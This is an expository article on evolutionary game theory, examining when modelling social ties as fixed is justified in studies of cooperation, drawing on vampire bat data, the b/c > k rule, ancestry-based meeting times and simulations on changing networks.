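# When fixed social networks are a fair approximation in the study of how cooperation evolves

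## What a fixed-network model assumes

In evolutionary biology, cooperation means helping another individual at some loss to oneself. Its spread is a puzzle because an individual who accepts help and gives none does better than the one who gives it. Part of the answer may lie in who interacts with whom. Many mathematical models place individuals on a social network, where each interacts with only a few others, and track whether helping spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Most of these models keep the network fixed throughout. Real relationships end, but the usual defence of this simplification is that they end slowly compared with how fast behaviour changes.

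Common vampire bats are one example. In *The social organization of the common vampire bat*, Wilkinson (1985) described three groups of 8 to 12 adult females at a site in Costa Rica, where each group had its own set of hollow trees for roosting by day. Over three years, certain pairs spent more time in the same tree than expected by chance, even after he allowed for bats that merely preferred the same trees. Females with such bonds also feed each other. A bat that fails on its nightly hunt often gets a meal of regurgitated blood from a companion, related or not. In *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, Ripperger and Carter (2021) found that relationships measured over 21 months of grooming and food sharing in captivity predicted which bats met while foraging, as recorded by proximity sensors. In *Vampire bats form "long-term reciprocal relationships"*,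 Carter told Science Focus that such help is puzzling because natural selection should remove a trait that helps others but disadvantages its owner, unless the helper also benefits.

Suppose that some bats share readily and others never do, and that the habit can pass from one bat to another by copying or by descent. (This is an assumption for the model, not a finding about bats.) Bonds between bats last for years, and whether sharing takes over the group will depend partly on who has a bond with whom. A fixed-network model sets those bonds at the start and never changes them.

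### The network and the game

A social network represents individuals as points, called nodes, and joins two nodes with a line if the individuals have some relationship. Researchers have drawn these lines based on grooming, physical proximity, fights and sex, and a line may record only that the relationship exists or also how strong it is, as *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network* explains. A line that stands for a lasting relationship is called a tie. An individual's degree, usually written *k*, is its number of ties, which is also its number of neighbours.

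On this network the individuals play the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, set out the payoffs for one pair as follows, from the point of view of the player on the left:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
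|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Player defects | *b* | 0 |

A player earns *c* more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But two cooperators each earn *b* − *c*, while two defectors earn nothing, which is why cooperation is worth explaining.

Each individual plays with all its neighbours and adds up the results. A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit *b* and loses *c* each time, so a cooperator with *k* neighbours, of whom *i* cooperate, gets *bi* − *ck*. A defector with *j* cooperating neighbours gets *bj*. If *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and everyone has four neighbours, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 15 − 4 = 11. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 15, but a defector with just one earns 5. So cooperators can do better than defectors if they mostly live next to each other, but not in a population where everyone meets everyone. For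 large populations and games that have little effect on fitness, Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the condition for selection to favour cooperation, *b*/*c* > *k*, which these numbers just satisfy.

Their model assumes that the graph "is fixed for the duration of the evolutionary dynamics", and most later work has adopted this assumption in some form. Nobody joins or leaves, and no ties form or end, until either cooperation or defection has taken over the whole population (fixation). The same ties determine both who receives help from whom and between whom strategies can spread.

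### Two ways for a strategy to spread

Strategies change hands in these models through strategy updating, which comes in a cultural and a genetic form.

In the cultural form, a randomly chosen individual at each step compares itself with its neighbours and either keeps its strategy or copies one of theirs. The better a neighbour has done in the game, the more likely the individual is to copy it. In the genetic form, which Ohtsuki and colleagues call death–birth updating, the randomly chosen individual dies. Its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with an offspring, each with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the offspring inherits its parent's strategy.

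The mathematics hardly distinguishes imitation from death followed by birth. Ohtsuki and colleagues obtain imitation from death–birth updating by making every individual its own neighbour, so that its present strategy competes with those of its other neighbours. In the model in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023), an individual who updates always copies a neighbour, and the formula is the same as for a death followed by a birth. The same equations therefore describe both people copying their neighbours' habits and insects replacing one another each summer.

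Both kinds of model count time in updates, though, and an update may represent a week or a generation. People can revise a habit many times in their lives, whereas an inherited strategy is replaced only when one person dies and another is born. Social ties that last the same number of years may therefore be nearly fixed relative to changes in habits but short-lived relative to changes in inherited strategies.

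### Slow ties and fast strategies

In *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, Antonioni and Tomassini (2011) give the standard justification for using a static network, which is that it is "an acceptable approximation when network changes are slow with respect to behavioral changes". They also call it a useful first step and note that in actual networks people leave, newcomers arrive, and links form and dissolve.

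To apply this criterion one needs to put a number on "slow". The natural measure is the relative tie lifetime, the average number of times each individual updates its strategy while a tie lasts:

relative tie lifetime = average duration of a tie ÷ average time between one individual's updates

Only the ratio of how long ties last to the time between reconsiderations of a behaviour matters. If ties last 10 years and each person reconsiders once a month, this ratio, the relative tie lifetime, is 10 × 12 = 120. It would be 2 if the same people reconsidered only every five years, and about a quarter if ties lasted a week and people reconsidered monthly.

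A value of 120 means that under one per cent of ties end in the time it takes everyone to update once. But someone with four ties, each lasting 120 updates, loses one about every 30 updates, and someone with thirty loses one every four.

Su and colleagues use a close relative of this measure. In their model, the whole population switches from one network to another at random moments, and they record the average number of times each individual updates before a switch. With 100 individuals, one of whom updates at each step, and a 1 in 1,000 chance per step that the network changes, a network lasts 1,000 steps on average and each individual updates ten times. This differs slightly from a tie's lifetime, because a tie present in both networks survives the switch. They treat the network as nearly fixed when this number is so large that the population reaches all cooperation or all defection before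 the network changes. This standard is strict because it compares the network's lifetime with the time a strategy takes to spread through the population, not with the time one individual takes to change strategy. Whether a value of 120 is enough therefore depends on how long the spread takes.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, use the inverse ratio, *W*, which is the time scale of strategy change divided by the time scale on which individuals adjust their ties. A relative tie lifetime of 120 corresponds very roughly to a *W* of 1/120, and as *W* approaches zero their model gives the same results as a fixed network. The match is loose because people in their model drop only ties to defectors, so how long a tie lasts depends on how the partner behaves. They also expect the two time scales to be comparable in realistic situations,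 though they did not measure them. If they are right, the usual justification for assuming a fixed network fails in ordinary cases.

The problem is more serious with genetic updating. A fixed-network model assumes that when an individual dies, the newcomer takes over all its ties. If ties instead ended when either partner died, and everyone had the same constant risk of death, the first death in a pair would come, on average, after half an average lifetime. Each individual is replaced once per lifetime, so the relative tie lifetime would be one half, even if partners never broke their ties while alive. For inherited strategies, the network can therefore change slowly only if offspring take over the ties of those they replace.

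A tie is different from a contact, such as a single conversation or an evening spent in the same tree. Contacts come and go far faster than anyone revises a strategy, and a fixed-network model also depends on this difference in speed. *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions* (2013) reports simulations of games on recorded sequences of contacts, with different intervals between strategy updates. At short intervals, strategies changed about as fast as the contacts did. When the interval covered the entire recording, the individuals were in effect playing on one fixed network, with each link weighted by all its contacts during the period. In one of the data sets, cooperation rose as the interval grew to two months, and at longer intervals the outcome was practically the same as on the fixed network.

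A fixed network is most plausible when strategies change slowly compared with contacts and quickly compared with ties. Researchers still routinely use networks that sum contacts over time. In *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026), individuals learn from one another on networks that change, but their payoffs come from a single network that pools all contacts over the recording. The paper uses the static case as the baseline for the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, the value of *b*/*c* above which selection favours cooperation.

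A common objection to fixed-network models is that interaction networks are "seldom static", as *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* puts it. The paper cites elephants, bottlenose dolphins, spotted hyenas and chimpanzees, which all live in groups that split and merge. But the fact that these groups change every day shows only that contacts are brief. Two elephants that part each morning may still keep a bond for decades, and it takes long records of known individuals to find out whether they do.

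### The same pairs, or the same pattern

Calling a social network stable can mean that the same pairs keep their ties. It can also mean that the network keeps its general shape, with about the same number of ties per member and about as much clustering into cliques, while the pairs change.

A network's overall structure can stay stable while people's positions in it change. Kossinets and Watts (2006), in *Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network*, reconstructed the network of 43,553 students and staff at a large university from the e-mails they exchanged over one academic year, counting two people as connected if each had written to the other in the past 60 days. Apart from seasonal changes such as the winter break, the network's average properties and its distribution of degrees (how many people had each number of contacts) held steady. But the people in the well-connected positions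 changed substantially over the year, and those who bridged separate circles did not do so indefinitely.

A much smaller study found the same thing in individuals. Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012), in *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, followed the phone calls of 24 students for 18 months as they left school for university or work. For each student, they divided the number of contacts present in both of two successive half-years by the number present in either. The average was 0.22 between the first and second half-years and 0.27 between the second and third. For two lists of equal length, 0.22 means that only a little over a third of the names recur. Yet as new contacts replaced old ones, the way each student divided calls between favourites and other contacts changed little, and it resembled the student's own earlier pattern more than other students' patterns.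 Leaving school is a time of upheaval, so turnover was probably higher than it would be for most adults, but that makes the persistence of the pattern more striking.

Crickets are the extreme case, since none survives from one year's network to the next. Fisher, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Tregenza (2016), in *Wild cricket social networks show stability across generations*, filmed a Spanish meadow population with one generation a year and built networks of matings and fights for six of those generations. They fitted a statistical model to each year's network and used it to simulate the others. A model from another year reproduced the typical number of steps between two crickets and the degree of clustering about as well as a model from the same year, but it did worse the more the two years differed in population size. They argue that a persisting structure matters for cooperation, because a strategy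 that exploits the network in one generation may fail in the next if the structure has changed.

A fixed-network model assumes that the same pairs keep their ties (or, with births and deaths, that the same places do), which is more than assuming that the network keeps the same overall shape. A cooperator's neighbours are disproportionately cooperators because one copied the other or both descend from the same parent. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that, in their model, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, leaving aside the place the two are competing for. The help a cooperator gets from this extra neighbour makes up for what it loses by helping. This advantage depends on which individuals are tied to each other, so giving everyone new neighbours at random would remove it, even if everyone kept the same number of ties and every statistic describing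 the network's shape stayed the same.

Antonioni and Tomassini simulated nearly this situation. They rebuilt the network at intervals by the same method while the players kept their strategies, and cooperation declined. Steady averages in a field study are therefore no evidence that its network changes slowly enough to count as fixed. The relevant evidence would be the share of pairs who still have a tie years later, compared with how often their behaviour changed in the meantime.

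## Theory: how a fixed network favours cooperation, and how long it must last

A fixed network can favour cooperation because neighbours copy one another, so cooperators end up next to other cooperators and get back some of the help they give. These steps take some number of strategy updates, and the network has to stay the same for at least that long.

### How copying produces clusters

In a large population of defectors where everyone has four neighbours, a single cooperator loses 4*c* and gains nothing, while each of its neighbours gains *b*, so it does worse than anyone else. But if the game has only a small effect on fitness (weak selection), who copies whom is mostly chance, and a neighbour may copy the cooperator anyway. The two cooperators then each receive *b* from the other. After more copying, the population consists of patches of cooperators and patches of defectors. Any habit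 that passed between neighbours, even a useless one, would form patches too.

Patches alone do not make cooperation spread, because the neighbours who benefit from a cooperator's help may also be its rivals. Under death–birth updating, the neighbours of a dead individual compete to fill its place, so rivals are two steps apart. Suppose that one rival is a cooperator and the other a defector. The cooperator has lost *kc* by helping its *k* neighbours. Both rivals received the same help, if any, from the dead individual, but the cooperator has the one extra cooperator described earlier among its other *k* − 1 neighbours, so it has received *b* more. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore *b* − *kc*, which is positive if *b*/*c* > *k*, so with four neighbours *b* must be more than four times *c*.

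If the game made no difference, a single cooperator in a random place would take over a population of *N* individuals with probability 1/*N*. Selection is said to favour cooperation if the game raises that probability above 1/*N*.

With imitation, Ohtsuki and colleagues find a stricter condition, *b*/*c* > *k* + 2. The updating individual also weighs its own payoff, and defectors at the edge of a patch earn more than cooperators there, so those defectors are less likely to switch. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked both rules by simulating networks of 100 or 500 individuals, running each simulation until the cooperators had vanished or taken over. They drew a new network after every thousand runs but never changed one during a run.

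### Tracing strategies back to a common ancestor

The rule *b*/*c* > *k* is an approximation for large populations, and its derivation assumes a network without loops. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) found an exact condition for cooperation to be favoured under weak selection on any fixed network. They did this by tracing strategies backwards in time. An individual took its strategy from a neighbour, who had taken it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the history of a strategy is a random walk on the network. The walks of two individuals eventually meet at their most recent common ancestor. The sooner the walks meet, the more likely the two individuals are to have the same strategy.

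They write τ*ij* for the average number of steps before the walks from individuals *i* and *j* meet. It is zero if *i* and *j* are the same individual, and otherwise

τ*ij* = 1 + ½ Σ*m* (*p*im τ*mj* + *p*jm τ*im*),

where *p*im is the chance that a step from *i* leads to *m*. In words, one of the two walks (either is equally likely) takes a step, and the calculation starts again from the new positions. There is one such equation for each pair, and a computer can solve them together. The same number also measures how long two individuals differ. If one cooperator appears in a random place and the game makes no difference, τ*ij* is the expected number of time steps during which *i* and *j* have different strategies, with one individual in the population updating at each step.

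Let *t*₁ be the average of τ for two neighbours, *t*₂ for the two ends of a two-step walk, and *t*₃ for the two ends of a three-step walk. Let *T* be the expected time until one strategy has taken over. A cooperator pays *c* throughout and has a cooperating neighbour for a time *T* − *t*₁. Its rival, two steps away, pays *c* for a time *T* − *t*₂ and receives *b* for a time *T* − *t*₃, because the rival's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator. Selection favours cooperation if the cooperator does better:

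−*cT* + *b*(*T* − *t*₁) > −*c*(*T* − *t*₂) + *b*(*T* − *t*₃).

*T* cancels, and the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is *t*₂/(*t*₃ − *t*₁).

On a regular network, where everyone has the same number of ties, the meeting times are simple. Two walks that start from the same individual take *N* steps on average to meet again. Allen and colleagues also derive a relation between successive meeting times: to get from *t*ₙ to *t*ₙ₊₁, add *N* times the chance that an *n*-step walk is back where it began, and subtract 1. A walk of no steps is certainly at its start, a one-step walk never is, and a two-step walk is with probability 1/*k*. Starting from zero, this gives

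- *t*₁ = *N* − 1
- *t*₂ = *N* − 2
- *t*₃ = *N* + *N*/*k* − 3

and therefore a critical ratio of (*N* − 2)/(*N*/*k* − 2), which is the formula that Allen and colleagues report. It may look odd that *t*₂ is smaller than *t*₁, but some two-step walks end where they began, and those count as zero.

| Population *N* | Neighbours *k* | *t*₁ | *t*₂ | *t*₃ | Critical *b*/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 99 | 98 | 122 | 4.26 |
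| 100 | 10 | 99 | 98 | 107 | 12.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 99 | 98 | 101 | 49 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 98 | 99 | none |
| 12 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | none |

The required ratio approaches *k* as the population grows. It is higher in a small population, and no benefit is large enough if everyone is tied to at least half the population. The last two rows use the sizes of Wilkinson's largest and smallest vampire bat groups, twelve and eight. If these groups were closed populations with four bonds per bat, the group of twelve would need a ratio of 10, and selection could never favour sharing through this mechanism in the group of eight. Real groups are rarely closed, so the figures only show how much a small population can raise the threshold.

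Allen and colleagues simulated irregular networks of 100 individuals, where cooperating cost 2.5 per cent of fitness, and found the formula highly accurate. They then applied it to 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 individuals. Cooperation could be favoured on 71 per cent of them, but it always required a benefit-to-cost ratio above the average number of ties per individual. On a star, where one individual has ties to everyone and the others have ties only to it, no ratio is high enough to favour cooperation, however long the network lasts.

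Ties of unequal strength can greatly help cooperation. Suppose each individual in a large population has one tie of strength 10 and four of strength 1, and that strength governs both how much a pair interacts and how often one copies the other. The critical ratio is then about 1.9, compared with 5 for five equal ties. Allen and colleagues take such results as an argument for the importance of stable partnerships, although their model varies only the strength of ties, all of which are permanent. If strong ties matter this much, the lifetime of an individual's strongest ties should matter more than the average lifetime of all its ties. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends the idea to networks where everyone has the same total strength of ties, and summarises the network's effect in one number, the effective number of neighbours.

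The result also depends on which relationships are counted. For Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses, Allen and colleagues found that a network of every observed association was so dense that it behaved like a population without structure. When the researchers gave most weight to preferred companions, the network could promote cooperation.

Researchers still use the ancestry method. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) derives its critical ratio from meeting times of this kind, and *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies the method to games that change during play, under death–birth updating. However, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) shows that judging which of two networks better supports the emergence of cooperation requires more than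 the critical ratio.

The method becomes slow for large networks, since 1,000 individuals require 499,500 equations. In *Evolution of Cooperation on Large Networks with Community Structure* (2019), Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues replaced the individual meeting times with an average and obtained a formula that uses only the population size and the mean and spread of the number of ties per individual. They applied it to populations divided into communities and found that a community in which more than half of all possible ties exist cannot favour cooperation by itself, but several of them can if a few ties connect them. With 100 individuals and 80 per cent of the possible ties present within each community, the critical ratio is about 200 for two communities and about 33 for four.

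Fotouhi and colleagues give no reason for keeping the network fixed, either there or in their preprint, *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (2018). The assumption comes with the standard framework and the ancestry method they adopt. It may be less restrictive in their case than it looks. Almost everyone in a dense community can copy almost everyone else, so it probably matters little if individual ties within the community form and break, as long as individuals stay in the same community. This is an inference from the mechanism, and they did not test it.

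### When the update rule removes the advantage

All of this depends on who competes with whom. In birth–death updating, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Under this rule, a cooperator competes with its neighbours, the individuals it helps.

For birth–death updating on a regular network, Allen and colleagues' condition on meeting times reduces to −*ct*₁ + *b*(*t*₂ − *t*₁) > 0. Since *t*₂ − *t*₁ is −1, a larger benefit hurts cooperators, and the condition never holds. Ohtsuki and colleagues had already reached this conclusion for large populations. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, proved it for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on a regular network.

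Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find this troubling because the two processes differ only in the order of birth and death. In both, fitness affects reproduction and death is random. Natural populations follow neither order strictly, so they propose a mixture of the two. On a regular network under pure birth–death updating, even permanent ties give cooperators no advantage, so it does not matter how slowly ties change.

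### Three standards of slowness

The derivations for death–birth updating and imitation contain three requirements that "slow" could refer to. The table gives each as a number of updates per individual, the unit of relative tie lifetime, for a population of 100 in which each individual has four neighbours.

| Standard | Ties must outlast | Step that needs it | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update standard | one strategy update | comparing the payoffs of rivals at one moment | about 1 update |
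| Cluster standard | the build-up of local clusters | assuming that a cooperator already has its extra cooperating neighbour | a few updates |
| Fixation standard | the whole spread of a strategy | adding up the advantage until one strategy has taken over | about 150 updates |

Neither Ohtsuki and colleagues nor Allen and colleagues distinguish these standards or give the times. They are inferences from the equations.

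**The update standard.** Allen and colleagues first use the payoffs on the network at one moment to work out how the frequency of cooperation changes at that moment. This step needs ties to last only from the game to the copying that follows. The case where ties do not last even that long follows from another version of the formula, in which individuals help along one network and copy along another. If the copying network is fixed but everyone plays the game with partners drawn afresh from the whole population, a cooperator receives no more help than its rivals, and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation. Cooperators still form clusters on the copying network, but their help no longer goes mainly to others in their cluster.

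Ohtsuki and colleagues follow two quantities, the overall frequency of a strategy and the chance that a neighbour of someone with that strategy has it too. Under weak selection the second settles much faster than the first, so they treat it as settled at all times. The cooperator's one extra cooperating neighbour and the rule *b*/*c* > *k* both follow from this assumption. According to their equation, about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to the settled value closes every *k*/(2(*k* − 2)) updates per individual, which is 1.5 updates with three neighbours, 1 with four and 0.6 with ten.

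The ancestry method gives the same answer. On a large network with few loops, the walks from two neighbours either meet soon or wander apart, and the chance that they meet soon is 1/(*k* − 1), or one third with four neighbours. The chance of a recent common ancestor is also one third for the two ends of a two-step walk, and one sixth for the ends of a three-step walk. A cooperator always loses *c*, while its rival loses *c* only in the third of cases where recent shared ancestry makes it a cooperator too, so the cooperator is behind by two thirds of *c*. Recent ancestry also gives the cooperator a cooperating neighbour in a third of cases and its rival one in a sixth, which puts the cooperator ahead by one sixth of *b*. The loss and the gain balance at *b*/*c* = 4, which equals *k*.

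On a large network of this kind, the rule depends only on recent ancestry. A third of neighbouring pairs have a recent common ancestor, about one update back. The other two thirds have one much further back, about 75 updates in a population of 100. By then the walks have spread across the network, so their starting points no longer matter.

Some networks take longer to settle. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the settling time is infinite because patches keep growing until one strategy has taken over, so Ohtsuki and colleagues had to treat that case separately. Tight communities are also slow. In a community of 50 where everyone is tied to everyone else and hardly any strategies arrive from outside, the walks from two members take about 25 updates per individual to meet. *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks* (2020) found in simulations that changing networks had less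 cooperation than their fixed counterparts only when they changed about as fast as strategies did, which left patterns of cooperation no time to stabilise.

The exact formula, which has 4.26 in place of 4, requires the network to stay fixed for longer. Allen and colleagues add up the cooperators' advantage from when the first cooperator appears until one strategy has taken over, and their ancestral walks move on the same network all the way back.

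Ohtsuki and colleagues' equation for chance fluctuations in a strategy's frequency, combined with a standard result from population genetics, gives the length of this period. A strategy that starts with one individual and takes over the population does so in about *N*(*k* − 1)/(*k* − 2) updates per individual. For *k* = 4, that is 150 updates in a population of 100 and 1,500 in a population of 1,000. If people reconsider their strategy once a month, this takes 12.5 years in the smaller population and 125 years in the larger.

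In the earlier example, ties last 10 years and updates are monthly, so the relative tie lifetime is 120. This is too short by the fixation standard, even in a population of 100, but about a hundred times longer than the cluster standard requires.

As the population grows, the time to fixation increases in proportion to *N*, while the rule *b*/*c* > *k* becomes more accurate. The calculation from recent ancestry suggests that the rule does not require ties to last until fixation. If it did, it would apply to hardly any large human population. When ties change, clusters lose some of their advantage, but they re-form within a few updates. If changes are rare enough for clusters to re-form between them, and everyone keeps about the same number of ties, the critical ratio should stay close to *k*. The old ratio no longer applies when changes alter the number of ties or move individuals between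 communities. Testing either case requires a model in which the network changes, and Su and colleagues extended the ancestry method to networks that switch.

Weak selection also matters here because it makes clusters settle long before the overall frequency of cooperation changes. If payoffs had a large effect on who copies whom, a strategy might spread in far fewer updates. The fixation standard would then be easier to meet, but one could no longer assume that the clusters had settled, so the derivation of *b*/*c* > *k* would fail at that step even on a permanent network.

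### Help that travels in chains

A network can also support cooperation without clusters of individuals who copied each other. Van Doorn and Taborsky (2011), in *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks*, study the strategy "help anyone, if helped by someone". Individuals can follow it without remembering who helped them, and experiments have found it in rats and people.

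In their model, an altruist who receives help passes help on to a random neighbour, and a defector keeps the benefit. One spontaneous act of help starts a chain that moves through the network at random until it reaches a defector. An altruist gains if the chain comes back to it. If a chain returns *r* times on average, selection favours altruists when *c* < *b* × *r*/(*r* + 1). To separate the effect of chains from the effect of clusters, the model lets strategies change only between generations and gives each newborn a random place on the network, so relatives do not end up next to each other.

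Chains rarely return when altruists are rare, so altruists must first become common enough by chance. On a published network of 62 bottlenose dolphins with 159 ties, they must make up 44 per cent of the population if *b*/*c* is 10, and 71 per cent if it is 5. Even so, in simulations with *b*/*c* = 5, altruists took less than a third as long, on average, to take over a population of defectors as defectors took to take over a population of altruists. In the long run, altruists made up 75 per cent of the population.

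While altruists are rare, the network's effect on cooperation depends on the chance that a neighbour passes help straight back, which is roughly one divided by the average number of ties. Once altruists are common, it depends on the mean access time, the average number of steps a chain of help needs to reach a given individual. If that individual is a defector, the chain ends there, so a long access time means that many acts of help take place first. Access times are longer when communities have few ties between them, because a chain tends to stay in the community where it started. A defector in one community therefore takes little from the others.

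To see whether real networks have these properties, van Doorn and Taborsky collected 19 published networks of vertebrates, from fish to primates. In all but three, the mean access time was higher than in random networks with similar connectivity. Two of the exceptions, a grooming network of collared mangabeys and one of the dolphin networks, were so densely connected that they resembled a population without structure. The third, a roosting network of Bechstein's bats, had two clear communities, but the one bat that linked them had more ties than any other, so chains passed easily between them. The study did not measure whether the animals use the strategy or how fast their ties change.

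The paper suggests, without testing it, that changes in the network would affect its predictions if they happened about as fast as the mean access time. This standard is separate from the other three because it counts acts of help, not strategy updates. Since newborns take random places, the network could probably be rearranged completely between generations without much effect, as long as it kept its general structure. Within a generation, it has to stay much the same while a chain of help travels through it. In a population of 62 where everyone has ties to everyone else, a chain needs 61 steps on average to reach a given individual. If each animal passed help on after a day, that would take about two months, and longer in a network with communities.

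Many of the 19 networks combine observations from long periods. Van Doorn and Taborsky point out that this overstates how many partners an animal has at any one time and understates how divided the population is, and that correcting for it would strengthen their result. Their argument holds if the divisions last. If animals move between communities while a chain of help is under way, the help can reach defectors elsewhere sooner than a snapshot of the network would suggest.

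## Theory: networks that change regardless of behaviour

If clusters of cooperators re-form within a few updates, a fixed network should be nearly accurate whenever ties last much longer than that. The cleanest test is to have ties end and form on a schedule that doesn't depend on who cooperates. Nobody drops a defector or seeks out a cooperator, so any effect on cooperation comes from the change itself.

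### The cost of random turnover

Adding turnover to Ohtsuki and colleagues' equation for clusters gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that everyone in a very large population always has *k* neighbours, and that each tie that ends gives way to a tie with a random stranger. Let *r* be the amount by which a cooperator's neighbour is likelier to cooperate than a defector's neighbour is, and let *L* be the relative tie lifetime. When an individual updates, it copies the neighbour at the other end of a given tie with probability 1/*k*, and the two are then alike. Otherwise it copies someone else, and the likeness across the tie becomes *r*², because it now runs through two ties. When the tie ends, the likeness between the new partners is zero. These effects balance when

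(*k* − 1)*r*² − *k*(1 + 1/(2*L*))*r* + 1 = 0,

and selection favours cooperation if *b*/*c* > *k*/((*k* − 1)*r*). With permanent ties, *r* is 1/(*k* − 1) and the rule *b*/*c* > *k* returns. Shorter lifetimes raise the critical ratio as follows.

| Relative tie lifetime (updates per individual) | Critical *b*/*c*, four neighbours | Critical *b*/*c*, eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 4 | 8 |
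| 120 | 4.03 | 8.04 |
| 20 | 4.20 | 8.27 |
| 10 | 4.38 | 8.53 |
| 2 | 5.74 | 10.56 |
| 1 | 7.27 | 13.01 |

Random turnover always makes cooperation harder in this calculation, but the requirement rises by less than a tenth when ties last ten updates. The increase is large only when ties last one or two updates, and it grows without limit as they become shorter. The calculation assumes that selection is weak, that everyone has the same number of ties and that the network has no communities. Much of the disagreement among published models comes from dropping one of these assumptions.

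### Random change on networks with hubs

Antonioni and Tomassini found a much larger loss. They simulated 2,000 players with an average of eight ties each, on networks where a few players, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Of the network types researchers had studied, this one helped cooperation most. Hubs that cooperate do well, and their ties are mostly to other cooperators, including other cooperating hubs.

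Players faced a range of Prisoner's Dilemmas, which include the donation game. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting against a cooperator paid between 1 and 2, and the exploited cooperator got between −1 and 0. Half the players cooperated at the start. A player who updated looked at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour had earned more, copied its strategy with a probability that grew with the difference. Antonioni and Tomassini averaged the final share of cooperators over the whole grid of payoffs, with 100 runs per combination. The average was only 0.131 on fixed networks, because the grid includes many payoffs under which cooperation dies out anyway.

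They then changed the network in three ways:

- Fresh networks: the periodic rebuilding already described, in which players keep their strategies.
- Edge swaps: two ties exchange ends, so that A–B and C–D become, for example, A–D and C–B. Everyone keeps the same number of ties.
- Rewiring: a player, usually a well-connected one, loses a tie, and the former partner forms a new tie, preferably with someone who already has many. Numbers of ties drift, roughly as they do in real social networks.

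The frequency *w* measures how often the network changes. For edge swaps, it is the number of swaps per update by a single player. *N* players with *k* ties each have *Nk*/2 ties in total, and each swap breaks two, so a tie survives *Nk*/(4*w*) single updates on average, or *k*/(4*w*) updates per player. With eight ties per player, a tie lasts 20 updates per player at *w* = 0.1 and 2 at *w* = 1. Rewiring breaks one tie at a time, so ties last twice as long. In the simulations with fresh networks, everyone updates at once and each network lasts 10 updates or 1.

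| Kind of change | Cooperation, fixed network | Cooperation, slower change (tie lifetime) | Cooperation, faster change (tie lifetime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh networks | 0.131 | 0.025 (10 updates) | 0.009 (1 update) |
| Edge swaps | 0.131 | 0.055 (20 updates) | 0.017 (2 updates) |
| Rewiring | 0.072 | 0.057 (40 updates) | 0.009 (4 updates) |

With edge swaps, the average level of cooperation falls by more than half when ties last 20 updates, whereas the calculation for eight neighbours puts the rise in the critical ratio at about 3 per cent. Part of this gap arises because the fixed and changing networks differ in structure. The original networks have many ties between their oldest hubs, and swaps scatter these ties, so the changing network soon has a less favourable structure. Antonioni and Tomassini give this as one reason for the loss. The rewiring simulations have a better control,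 because their fixed network had already been rewired before play began. In these simulations, ties lasting 40 updates reduced cooperation by about a fifth, and ties lasting 4 updates eliminated nearly all of it.

Hubs probably account for much of the rest. If each tie lasts 20 updates, a hub with 100 ties loses five of them each time it updates. A cooperating hub that has converted its neighbours therefore keeps receiving new ones it has not converted. Payoffs also strongly affect copying in these simulations, so a hub that exchanges cooperating neighbours for defectors quickly becomes less likely to be copied.

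How much cooperation falls when the network changes depends on how players update their strategies and which game they play. When players always copied their most successful neighbour, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was already rare on the fixed network (0.030), and using a new network at every step reduced it only to 0.021. In the Snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better reply to a defector, frequent edge swaps reduced cooperation from 0.825 to 0.591.

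A follow-up, *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012), reports similar tests with 4,000 players on networks built to resemble social ones. It also attributes the loss of cooperation to fast rewiring, which destroys each individual's surroundings before cooperators can form stable clusters.

### Playing on recorded contacts

Simulations on recorded human contacts mostly give the opposite result. *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks* uses recordings of who was near whom among 113 people at a conference, 92 in an office, and two groups of pupils at a high school in Marseille, 180 in one year and 327 in the next. The recordings last between two and a half days and two weeks. The simulations divide each recording into windows of one to 24 hours and make a network, or snapshot, for each window by linking any two people who met during it. Everyone plays *g* rounds on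 a snapshot before the next one replaces it, and the sequence repeats when it runs out. Everyone may revise their strategy after each round, so *g* is the number of updates per individual on each snapshot. The fixed network used for comparison links any two people who met at any time in the recording.

Over a broad range of *g*, and for nearly every level of temptation to defect, the changing networks ended with more cooperators than the fixed one. They had fewer only when *g* was small, so that the network changed about as fast as strategies did. An earlier simulation study of recorded contacts had concluded that changing contacts favour selfishness. *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks* attributes this conclusion to the earlier study's use of a single round per snapshot.

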